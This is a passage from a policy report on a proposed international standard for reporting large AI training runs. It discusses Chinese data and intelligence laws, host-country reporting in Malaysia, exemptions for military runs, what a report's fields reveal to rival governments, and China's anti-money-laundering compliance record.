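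| China | Companies need approval to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies, and Beijing could ban compliance under Decree 835 | The authorities could punish the Alibaba group in China |

The Malaysian operator probably cannot answer the question alone, because it knows Alibaba but not Alibaba's customers. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Johari advises companies in its position that anyone who wants American GPUs must follow American rules, but that advice does not release Alibaba from its promises to customers.

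How Chinese law applies depends heavily on where Alibaba keeps the file. Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers data stored in China, so its wording would not cover a file that Alibaba collected and kept in Malaysia. If the Hangzhou developer's ownership papers were on a server in China, Alibaba could argue it was giving them to a chip supplier, not a law-enforcement body, but that argument is weak if everyone knows the supplier is collecting them for BIS. But under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice could declare the American demand improper and forbid Chinese companies to help with it, wherever the file was.

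A common standard could remove most of this conflict. Malaysian law would require Alibaba to give the customer's name, owner and chip numbers to a Malaysian regulator, which would confirm to the supplier that the file was complete. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. Beijing would have agreed to the check in advance, and no American company or agency would demand records from Alibaba.

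But BIS would still want to know whether the customer was Chinese, because the licence depends on it. As long as Alibaba could lose the chips by answering honestly, it would have a reason to avoid finding out who owned its customers. The standard would remove that reason only if Washington let some Chinese customers rent chips in return for being reported.

### The case for reporting to the host country

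Malaysia can require reports from every data centre on its territory, whether the owner is Chinese, American or Malaysian. It can also inspect the centres and withdraw their permits. Beijing would find it hard to call this an extraterritorial demand, since any country may regulate machines inside its borders, and China requires the same of Amazon's partners in Ningxia. A host-country rule could also cover Huawei's chips, which the remote access rule may not reach because that rule works mainly through suppliers of American technology.

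Malaysia's economic interests could make it either strict or lenient. Data centres accounted for 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, so it has good reason to keep Chinese customers. But uncertainty about US plans has also held up investment. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled until Washington clarified its plans. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, wants a confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Data centres would have more reason to support such a system than a rule under which their customer lists went straight to Washington.

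Reporting to the host would not catch a developer that split a training run between countries. Suppose the Hangzhou developer did half of a 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP training run in Inner Mongolia and the other half in Johor. China and Malaysia would each see 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. To detect this, the two governments would have to compare their records of large customers below the threshold. They would also need to record each customer's ultimate parent, because the developer might appear in China under its credit code and in Malaysia as a Singapore company.

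Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report to the customer's home government, which would give Beijing both halves. But a developer that rents restricted Nvidia chips abroad may not want its own government to have a full record of them, and Washington would not want to depend on Beijing for information about chips in Malaysia. It would be better for the host government to receive the report first and send agreed parts to other governments.

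### What Beijing could demand from the parent company

A host country such as Malaysia can require Alibaba to keep its customer files there, but it cannot stop Chinese officials from asking Alibaba's headquarters for them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request their help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security authorities need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The authorities must first go through what the law calls a strict approval procedure.

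Neither law states whether a company must hand over data that a foreign subsidiary holds. Huawei has argued that Chinese law does not oblige it to spy for the government or give the government access to its customers' networks abroad. A subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could also refuse on the grounds that local law forbids the disclosure. But if staff in China can open the files, the subsidiary may never learn that anyone has requested them, since people who help the intelligence services must keep secret what they learn.

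The CLOUD Act of 2018 also requires American companies to produce data they control when their government orders it, even if the data is stored abroad. But they can challenge these orders in independent courts, and some have, while a Chinese company has no comparable way to resist its security services. A German carmaker that rented chips from Alibaba in Frankfurt would therefore have reason to worry about a standard that required Alibaba to collect the names of the carmaker's owners and its plans for a new model.

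But the carmaker already faces much of this risk, because Alibaba knows its name, its payments and how many chips it uses. The standard would mainly add information about who owns the customer and what it uses the chips for. Customers could give that information directly to the host country's regulator, which would issue a reference number for the provider to keep. China's online identity service can similarly confirm a person's identity without passing on their documents. Alibaba could then refuse to rent a large cluster to anyone without a number. If Chinese officials demanded a customer's file, Alibaba's headquarters would have the number and the usage records but not the owner's name or the stated purpose.

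## Treat military and state customers

Every government that joined a common standard would probably want to keep its armed forces and intelligence agencies out of it. A report on a military training run would give a rival the cluster's location, the number of chips and the dates they were in use. Those details could help the rival choose targets or guess when a new weapon system would be ready. Chinese officials could also classify the records as state secrets.

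A military exemption does limited damage if the armed forces train models on their own machines at their own bases, because outsiders know roughly which sites are missing from the reports. It does more damage when military and civilian customers share cloud companies, because some of each company's customers then disappear from the reports, and a government can hide a civilian training run by calling it military. Chinese policy encourages this sharing, but Western armed forces also rent from the big commercial cloud companies.

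### What military-civil fusion means

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines China's policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合) as a two-way flow of technology and other resources between the military and civilian sectors. The definition appears in CSET's translation of *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a government plan for 2016 to 2020 that lists the Tianhe-2 supercomputer among the policy's successes. A military university built Tianhe-2, and a civilian centre in Guangzhou runs it for outside users, so shared computing has been part of fusion for at least a decade.

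A later State Council guideline extended the idea by calling for more sharing of military and civilian resources and closer integration of large military test facilities, according to China Daily's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017). In September 2017 the Communist Party's commission on military–civil fusion also called for the armed forces to use cloud computing in logistics (China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration*).

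Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often. Chapter 56 of the current five-year plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*) refers instead to "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" in its heading. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) argues that Beijing dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but kept the policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* also counts fusion among the plan's priorities.

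### How far fusion has gone

The best evidence comes from the contracts the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and studied the 338 that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions did.

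The state-owned companies still got bigger contracts, worth $747,340 on average, compared with $170,048 for companies without declared state ownership. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

An earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, also found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. Its sample was much smaller, with 343 contracts from April to November 2020 (CSET, *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*). Civilian universities also win defence contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI systems in 2023 and 2024, some for work on drone swarms (Chin, *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*).

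These studies are good evidence that the PLA buys AI from many civilian organisations, but weaker evidence that fusion policy is the reason. McFaul and colleagues say that link is unclear. Their data leaves out classified contracts, and they sorted companies by the ownership those companies disclosed. They did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, so the high share of private companies applies only to repeat winners.

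The notices contain little information about who rents large clusters. The 2,090 that list a price total $535.5 million. At $1 per chip-hour, that would pay for about six rentals the size of the Hangzhou developer's, but the contracts also cover drones, simulators, translation software and much else. If the PLA does very large training runs, it probably owns the chips or pays for them through contracts it doesn't publish.

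Some researchers think Western accounts exaggerate military-civil fusion. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (CNAS, 2021) to correct common misconceptions in Washington. In a commentary for Defense One (2021), they called the first Trump administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic". They cited its attempt to ban TikTok as an "active" participant in fusion, although the administration produced little evidence of harm to national security. But they considered the underlying concerns legitimate, since Chinese companies had secretly passed sensitive technology to the military on several occasions. Kania still told a US congressional commission in 2023 that fusion was an important part of Beijing's strategy (*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*).

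Chinese sources also describe problems with fusion. The 2016 plan admits that the departments responsible for it coordinate poorly. *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革* (2019), by Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar who supports the policy, describes delays, obstacles and a persistent divide between the military and civilian sectors. *Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025) describes the newer policy of "National Strategic Integration" as opaque and still at an early stage. A foreign government would therefore be wrong to assume that every Chinese cloud customer works for the PLA, but it could not rule out military use just because a customer was a private company.

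### Western armed forces on commercial clouds

The US Defense Department has a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). The US Navy has placed orders with all four companies, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy Announces Cloud Computing Task Orders*. MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* describes growing use of the contract by the Air Force and plans for a successor.

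Amazon, the only bidder, won a $398 million order to provide the Missile Defense Agency with off-premises cloud services for two and a half years (OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026)). American intelligence agencies are also customers. The CIA signed its first large cloud contract with Amazon in 2013 and added four other companies in 2020.

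Washington therefore can't treat shared suppliers as a purely Chinese problem. American companies, though, can turn down military work, as Google did in 2018 when it declined to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after its employees protested. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse. Amazon also keeps secret and top-secret data in separate cloud regions, which makes the customers who use them easier to tell from commercial ones.

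The EU AI Act already exempts AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation behind them is public or private. If someone later uses an exempt system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to it. Police work is not exempt unless it falls under national security.

A common standard should keep the exemption at least that narrow. Exempting all "state customers" would be far too broad in China, where state-owned companies and local governments own many of the computing centres. It would cover a state bank's chatbot and a provincial weather model. Only armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies working for them have a strong case for exemption.

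### Four ways to write the exemption

**Exempting every military run** would mean that the provider files nothing on any run with a military or national-security purpose, wherever it takes place. A foreign government would know only what it could already learn from satellite photographs, chip purchases and company announcements. A state could hide a civilian run just by having its defence ministry certify it as military.

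The developer might expose the false label later by selling the model. If a model on the market had clearly taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train and nobody had reported the run, the other side would have reason to ask questions. A developer that offered the model in the EU would also have to notify the European Commission, whose threshold is ten times lower. But these clues would appear only after training had ended, and would not appear at all if the state kept the model to itself.

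Governments could instead list particular data centres and exempt only the runs there. A military customer at an ordinary commercial site would then appear in the reports like any other customer. The United States and China already accept a similar arrangement for nuclear power. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they list civilian facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may inspect and leave their weapons plants off the list.

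A compute list would have to name the exempt sites, and defence ministries would dislike this because a rival could use the list to choose targets. A state could also cheat by moving a civil run to an exempt site or by listing a commercial data centre as exempt, so the standard would need to cap the total capacity of these sites. Even a low cap would allow many large runs. Sites with 5% of China's AI computing capacity in mid-2026, about 110 EFLOPS, could carry out 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year at 40% of peak speed.

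Satellites could reveal new buildings and power lines at a listed site, but they would be less useful if the operator put faster chips into an existing building.

Each government would declare the total computing its armed forces and intelligence agencies used in a year, without naming users or sites. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons has a comparable rule. Such a country can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, but does not have to reveal classified details of the military activity. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

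Computing is harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can measure nuclear material before it leaves their supervision and again when it returns, but a finished training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. If China declared 10^27 FLOP of military computing, including the Hangzhou run at 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, nobody abroad could pick out that run, even though it would make up 11% of the total.

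A foreign government could compare the declared total with China's installed capacity and its reported civil runs. This comparison would expose only very large discrepancies, because most computing power goes to uses too small to report.

With no exemptions, the provider would report every run above the threshold, but only a few cleared officials on each side would see the military reports. A state would gain much less from labelling a civil run as military than it would if military runs were exempt, since the officials would still receive all eight fields. They could expose a false label by comparing the stated purpose with the developer's products and public contracts.

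Neither the Pentagon nor the PLA is likely to let a rival read about individual training runs. That would be a much bigger concession than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The provider could seal the report instead. It would give the foreign government a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the report combined with a secret random number. The code would not reveal the report, and unless a dispute arose, each side would know only how many military runs the other had registered. In a dispute, the provider could disclose the report and the random number, and the foreign government could check that nobody had changed the report since it was sealed. The check would not show whether the report was accurate to begin with.

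Under any of these designs, one side might suspect the other of having an undeclared military site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. No member has ever used this right. The procedure would need changes for computing, because chemical inspectors can take samples even when the computers are logged off, but compute inspectors need the usage logs. If the host withheld the logs, inspectors would at least need to be able to count the chips and read the electricity meters.

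### If the Hangzhou developer has a defence contract

Suppose the PLA pays the Hangzhou developer $170,000, about the average for private suppliers in McFaul and colleagues' sample, to adapt its new model for military translation. Renting the chips for the run costs $86 million at $1 per chip-hour, so the contract would cover about 0.2% of that cost. The run is almost entirely civil, but a lenient rule could still treat it as military.

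| Design | If any military use qualifies | If only exclusively military runs qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt every military run | No report | Full report |
| Exempt named facilities | Full report, unless the Inner Mongolia site is on the list | Full report, even if the site is on the list |
| Report an anonymous total | The run's FLOP goes into the national total | Full report |
| Exempt nothing, but restrict the readers | All eight fields go to the restricted readers | All eight fields go to the usual recipients |

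The word "exclusively" therefore matters more in this case than the choice of design. A common standard should adopt it from the EU AI Act, along with the rule that the exemption ends when someone uses the model for civilian purposes. If the developer claimed that the whole run was for the PLA and then sold the model to online shops, its provider would have to file a full report on the day of the first sale. The defence ministry should also have to certify a military run before it starts. Otherwise, the ministry could relabel a civil run as soon as a foreign government asked about it.

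Naming facilities, combined with the "exclusively" test, probably leaves the fewest gaps of the designs that a defence ministry might accept. The Inner Mongolia site would stay in the reports as long as it served ordinary customers, and the provider would not have to judge what each customer was working on. The Pentagon would probably object to disclosing where its top-secret cloud regions are, but it might accept a confidential list, which the other government could still check against satellite photographs.

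A developer that admitted to working for the PLA could lose access to American chips, because US export rules restrict sales of many technologies to Chinese military users. Developers therefore have their own reason to hide defence contracts, and a report that had to list every one would encourage them to lie. It would be enough for the provider to state whether the run was exclusively military.

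A foreign government would learn little about the translation system itself under any version of the exemption. Adapting a finished model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it, so the military part of the developer's work would fall far below the threshold.

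## Work out what a training-run report tells a rival government

A foreign government can learn more from a training-run report than the report's eight fields contain, because it can calculate missing details and compare reports over time. Some of this information is already public, especially for data centres in the United States. It is much harder for outsiders to find out which customer is using which chips at which site, and that is the most valuable information in the report.

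### From the total to the number of chips

Suppose Beijing shares a run's total FLOP and dates but withholds the type and number of chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 180 days averages about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the same as the Hangzhou developer's rate.

To estimate the number of chips, a rival divides this rate by the speed each chip sustains, which is its peak speed multiplied by the share of the peak it achieves. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak of about 800 trillion FLOP per second, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts it at one-third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation of chips that needs a US licence for export to China. With rounded speeds, the estimates are:

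| Chip (peak FLOP per second) | Number at 30% of peak | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Huawei card (280 trillion) | 77,000 | 57,000 | 46,000 |
| Ascend 910C (800 trillion) | 27,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (2,400 trillion) | 8,900 | 6,700 | 5,400 |

A rival that does not know the chip type can only estimate the cluster at between 5,400 and 77,000 chips. If it knows they are Ascend 910Cs, the range narrows to 16,000–27,000.

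Naming the site can give away the chip type. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, that has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and probably uses 910C chips and older 910B chips. Epoch estimates that the campus holds about 105,000 of the newer chips and 8,000 of the older ones, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. If a report named this site, leaving the chip field blank would hide very little.

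Knowing the cluster's power draw would narrow the range further. The Horinger figures imply about 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the other equipment. If a rival learned that the cluster drew 30 MW, it would estimate 20,000 chips, or 18,000 to 22,000 allowing for a 10% error either way. But the 1.5 kW is an estimate, and Heim and colleagues caution that power consumption does not rise in proportion to computing. The eight fields also don't include power draw. Satellite images can help a rival estimate a whole building's power draw, but not that of one customer among several.

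If the report includes the number of chips, a rival can calculate how efficiently the developer used them. Running 20,000 Ascend 910Cs at full speed for 180 days would produce 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reported total of 10^26 means that the developer achieved 40% of the peak. That figure is valuable because outsiders disagree about how well Chinese chips work in large clusters. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses, for example, whether the delivery company Meituan could plausibly have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as it claims. A standard that assumed 40% for everyone would keep the real efficiency secret, but it would make the total less accurate. The total would be a third too high for a developer that achieved only 30%.

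### What a series of reports adds

Adding up the chips used in all the training runs under way on a given day gives a minimum for the number installed in the country. If reports showed 100,000 Ascend 910Cs in use in January and 180,000 in July, China would have at least 180,000. The additional 80,000 would not necessarily be newly made, because some may have been running chatbots in January. Even so, a reliable minimum would help foreign analysts, who now estimate Huawei's output partly from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026.

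Training-run reports are a poor guide to how many chips a company has stockpiled, because stored chips aren't used in training. A government that knew how many chips the company had bought could subtract those used in reported runs, but the remainder would include chips in use for smaller jobs.

Smuggled chips are much easier to find. A report of unlicensed Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia would give American investigators the user, the place and the quantity. Reports from other countries could be just as incriminating, because any cluster large enough for a reportable run would be far above the licence threshold in the remote access rule. Practically every reportable run by a Chinese company on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would be evidence of a breach, unless someone had obtained a licence.

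Journalists have already found similar evidence in ordinary loan documents. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that documents in a Chinese credit database showed the AI developer Moonshot renting 32 servers inside China with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. After Bloomberg asked the companies for comment, the documents no longer mentioned Moonshot, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片*. Moonshot denied involvement in the loans, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the servers had an export licence. The documents valued each server at RMB 13.5 million, about 350% above the going rate in the United States (The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*).

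If each server held the usual eight chips, the whole rental would produce only about 4% of 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, so no training-run report would have mentioned it. The loan papers also gave prices, which the eight-field report omits. In a separate case, serial numbers in financing papers placed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Blackwell chips surface at Shanghai data centre linked to blacklisted Megaspeed*. Serial numbers can help investigators trace a machine to its first buyer, so a standard that China might accept should leave them out.

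A rival could also use the reports to forecast when the next model will be released. A report filed when the developer signs the contract reveals when the training run is planned to end. If the developer released its last two models about two months after training, the rival could predict the next release to within a few weeks.

The press already makes rougher forecasts. The Information reported in July 2026 that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor to its Kimi K3 model. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, the same report said Moonshot had trained K3 across at least two Chinese clouds because no single cloud had enough of these chips. A rival that saw only one cloud's report would underestimate a model trained this way.

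### Which fields matter most

An intelligence service would probably rank the fields as follows:

| Rank and fields | Use to a rival | Already public | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site and customer | Choosing where to steal a model or disrupt its training | Location and rough size of many large sites; a few customers | Confirmation of who is training where |
| 2. Chip type and number | Enforcing sanctions and estimating supply | Estimates for some sites, company announcements, scattered loan papers | Which developer has which chips |
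| 3. Dates | Forecasting releases | Construction dates and press reports of plans | Start and end of training for an unreleased model |
| 4. Total FLOP | Estimating capability | Estimates after release, if the developer publishes enough detail | A figure before release, or for a model that stays secret |

The site and customer matter most because they could help a thief find the finished model's files, and anyone who copies those files gets the result of the whole run. The other three fields matter less. The owner's name could support sanctions against a company, but a rival can often infer the provider from the site and learns almost nothing from a stated purpose such as "training a general-purpose language model".

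The locations are often already known. Epoch AI has dated the opening of several buildings at Horinger from satellite images in which the cooling fans appear to be turning. The first was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026. Epoch estimated the power by counting and measuring the cooling equipment and working out how much heat it could remove. It then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

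These images do not show who rents the chips, but press reports sometimes do. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek is building its own data centre in Inner Mongolia and wants to equip it with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The article describes a plan, so a rival would still value an official record of what the company actually installed.

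Spies and saboteurs could still benefit from a precise list of sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers this objection and finds that similar worries in nuclear arms control proved manageable with some preparation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI models, unlike missile silos, can be copied over the internet.

Chip type is much harder to learn from public sources. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu was the only notable developer whose own training documents recorded the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on them too but has not disclosed this in its model documentation.

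The total FLOP gives a reasonable first estimate of a model's capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and results on standard tests. A difference in compute is strong evidence of a difference in capability when one model used a hundred times as much as another, but weak evidence when it used only twice as much, because better methods can easily make up the difference.

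The compute total can also understate a model's capability if the developer trained it on another model's outputs. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) also quotes his claim that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right about the outputs, K3 would be more capable than its own training compute suggests. His claim about the chips shows how readily Washington uses the kind of information in the customer, site and chip fields as grounds for an accusation.

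### Which government would learn more

Washington would probably learn more from these reports than Beijing would, because less is public about Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Only three are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. American sites have more public records. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses regulatory filings as well as images to estimate the site's power and chips. It also suggests that Google DeepMind is the user, though it marks this as speculative.

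The same gap exists for companies in Epoch AI's estimates, which Beijing can read for free. Epoch estimates the Nvidia chips of each large American cloud company separately but assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group (Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026)). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers how much computing power five leading developers use, all American.

Public trackers estimate an American company's computing capacity, but not the start date or total FLOP of a model it hasn't announced. American reports would give Beijing both, and Beijing would probably receive more reports than it sent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. If large runs followed the same proportions, Beijing would receive nearly five reports for every one it sent.

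Washington could do more damage with each report than Beijing could, because it can try to cut off the supplier or data centre that provides the chips. China has no comparable control over the chips that OpenAI uses. Reports would also show which Chinese developers depended on restricted imports and which could manage with Huawei's chips. The shortage of Chinese chips is already public. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that the company cannot even satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

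The two governments would therefore want to protect different fields in the report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes declarations of chip ownership as less sensitive than declarations of chip use. That probably holds for American developers, whose main secrets concern the models they are training. But for a Chinese company with smuggled chips, admitting that it has them may be more dangerous than disclosing how it uses them.

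### Reassurance or help for a rival

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" in arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this idea to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because inspections reveal more when a technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. It argues that an agreement limited to superintelligence has a better chance, and that an imperfect balance between transparency and security could be enough for one.

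Supporters of reporting can argue that it could keep a rival government from overestimating a training run. A government that saw only satellite images of Horinger might fear that Huawei was using the whole campus to train a single model. At 40% of peak speed, the site could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. If the largest reported run there was 10^26 FLOP, the rival could lower its estimate by a factor of five and might feel less pressure to race.

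That works only if the rival believes the reports are complete. A 20,000-chip run would leave about 93,000 of Horinger's chips unaccounted for, and they could be serving chatbots or training something secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the problem of finding the chips from the problem of checking that nobody is using them for a large run. Satellite images help find the chips but can't show what they are computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests adding such images to the tools for checking future agreements.

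Critics can reply that the reports would mainly serve export controls. ChinaTalk has argued that Washington needs a customer-identification scheme to enforce its existing restrictions and find out how companies get round them. Chinese officials could fairly cite that argument as a reason for suspicion.

The objection is strongest for the chip type. A safety regulator needs to know how large a run is, but it needs the make of the chips mainly to check the provider's arithmetic. The objection is weakest for the total FLOP, because the reporting threshold is based on that figure and it is the least useful one for espionage.

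### Ways to reveal less

**Ranges instead of exact figures** work only if they cover every related field. Suppose a report gives the total as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival that knew the dates and the chip type would estimate between 16,000 and 80,000 Ascend 910Cs, instead of the 16,000 to 27,000 it would estimate from an exact total of 10^26. But if the report listed exactly 20,000 chips, the rival could calculate a total of 0.75 to 1.24 × 10^26. If the total and the chip count were both ranges, however, a foreign regulator might not notice that a developer had nearly tripled its training compute between two models.

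If governments exchanged reports a year after each run, the dates would be little use for forecasting, and a thief would learn only where an older model was. The delay would do less to protect companies with restricted chips, because American investigators could still act on a year-old report. It would also greatly reduce the reports' safety benefit, because nobody abroad could ask about a dangerous run before the model existed, and two governments would discover a run split between their countries only after it had ended.

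Beijing already publishes national capacity figures, so it might accept a quarterly total for all reportable runs. This would protect individual developers only if enough of them were included. If the total was 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP for two runs and outsiders could estimate one at 2.1 × 10^26 from the developer's own publications, they could calculate that the other used about 1.3 × 10^26. With 30 runs, this subtraction would rarely work. But with only a total, a foreign government could not ask about a particular run or match the two halves of a run that had been split.

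**Removing names** would hide very little because, as Heim and colleagues point out, few customers of any provider have enough computing power to train a frontier model. A nameless report of 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia would still identify DeepSeek. Removing names would also prevent a regulator from adding up a customer's use across several clouds. A permanent code for each customer would let the regulator do this, but a rival that identified a customer once could then recognise it in every later report.

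The strongest protection would come from the sealed reports suggested for military runs. Each government would give the other a cryptographic code for every civilian run and disclose the report's contents only if challenged. The code must include a secret random number, because there are so few plausible customers, sites and chips that a rival could otherwise calculate the code for each combination until one matched. Sealing each field separately would let a government disclose the total FLOP in a dispute without revealing the chip type. If a government handed over the codes in quarterly batches, its rival could count the runs but not tell when each one started.

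Sealing the reports would deprive the other government of nearly all its early warning. It would have no reason to challenge a particular run unless it had evidence from elsewhere, such as a surprisingly capable model or a new building. If a developer trained a model in a shared data centre and kept it secret, there might be no such evidence.

Future hardware could make some of these compromises unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes equipping AI systems with devices that could prove compliance with an agreed rule while keeping other information secret. Under a compute standard, such a device might confirm that a run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP without disclosing the customer, the site or the exact total. Heim and colleagues describe a simpler version based on confidential computing, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested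 it in commercial data centres. China would also need to trust the device's designer, or build its own device and persuade Washington to trust it.

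## Predict compliance from China's record in similar schemes

China already belongs to international schemes that require companies to check their customers and governments to exchange some of the results. It has usually written the required rules into law, enforced them unevenly and shared individual records slowly. The best-documented case is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that served as a model for the compute proposals. China has been a full member since 2007, according to its central bank, the People's Bank of China.

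### How an evaluation works

FATF's members review one another. A team of outside experts studies a country's laws, asks its officials for evidence and visits for a few weeks. The members then discuss the team's report and adopt it at a plenary meeting. As FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) explains, a country gets two sets of marks:

- **Technical compliance** measures how far the country has put FATF's 40 recommendations into its laws and institutions. The ratings are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant.
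- **Effectiveness** measures how well the system works. The team rates 11 goals, called "immediate outcomes", as high, substantial, moderate or low.

If a compute standard used the same method, a Chinese law requiring cloud companies to identify the owners of large customers would earn a good technical rating. The effectiveness rating would depend on whether Alibaba Cloud actually identified them.

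FATF can put a country with bad enough results on its public list of countries under "increased monitoring", often called the grey list. The country must then commit to an action plan with deadlines, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Foreign banks tend to be more suspicious of customers from listed countries, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the list in October 2026. It has never listed China or the United States.

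The team that evaluated China spent 9 to 27 July 2018 in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff led the team, which included a New Zealand police detective and a Portuguese prosecutor. An American was among the four people who reviewed its report, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019). Beijing therefore accepts foreign experts examining how its system works. But such a team doesn't need to take customers' files back to its members' governments, so Beijing's acceptance is weak evidence that it would hand over training-run reports.

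### China's marks in 2019

FATF rated China compliant on 7 recommendations, largely compliant on 15, partially compliant on 12 and non-compliant on 6. On effectiveness, it gave China three substantial ratings, four moderate, four low and none high. The table shows the ratings that matter most for a compute standard. FATF has since updated the ratings on recommendations but not those on effectiveness.

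| Subject | Technical rating, 2019 | Technical rating, November 2022 | Effectiveness of the related outcome, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Low |
| Record-keeping | Compliant | Compliant | Low (same outcome as customer checks) |
| Ownership of companies | Non-compliant | Partially compliant | Low |
| Financial intelligence unit | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |
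| Legal assistance to other countries | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |

China's rules on customer checks were good in 2019, but FATF found that banks and other financial companies applied them ineffectively, particularly when identifying and verifying their customers' owners. The companies did better at keeping records, which is encouraging for compute because cloud companies also keep detailed records for billing.

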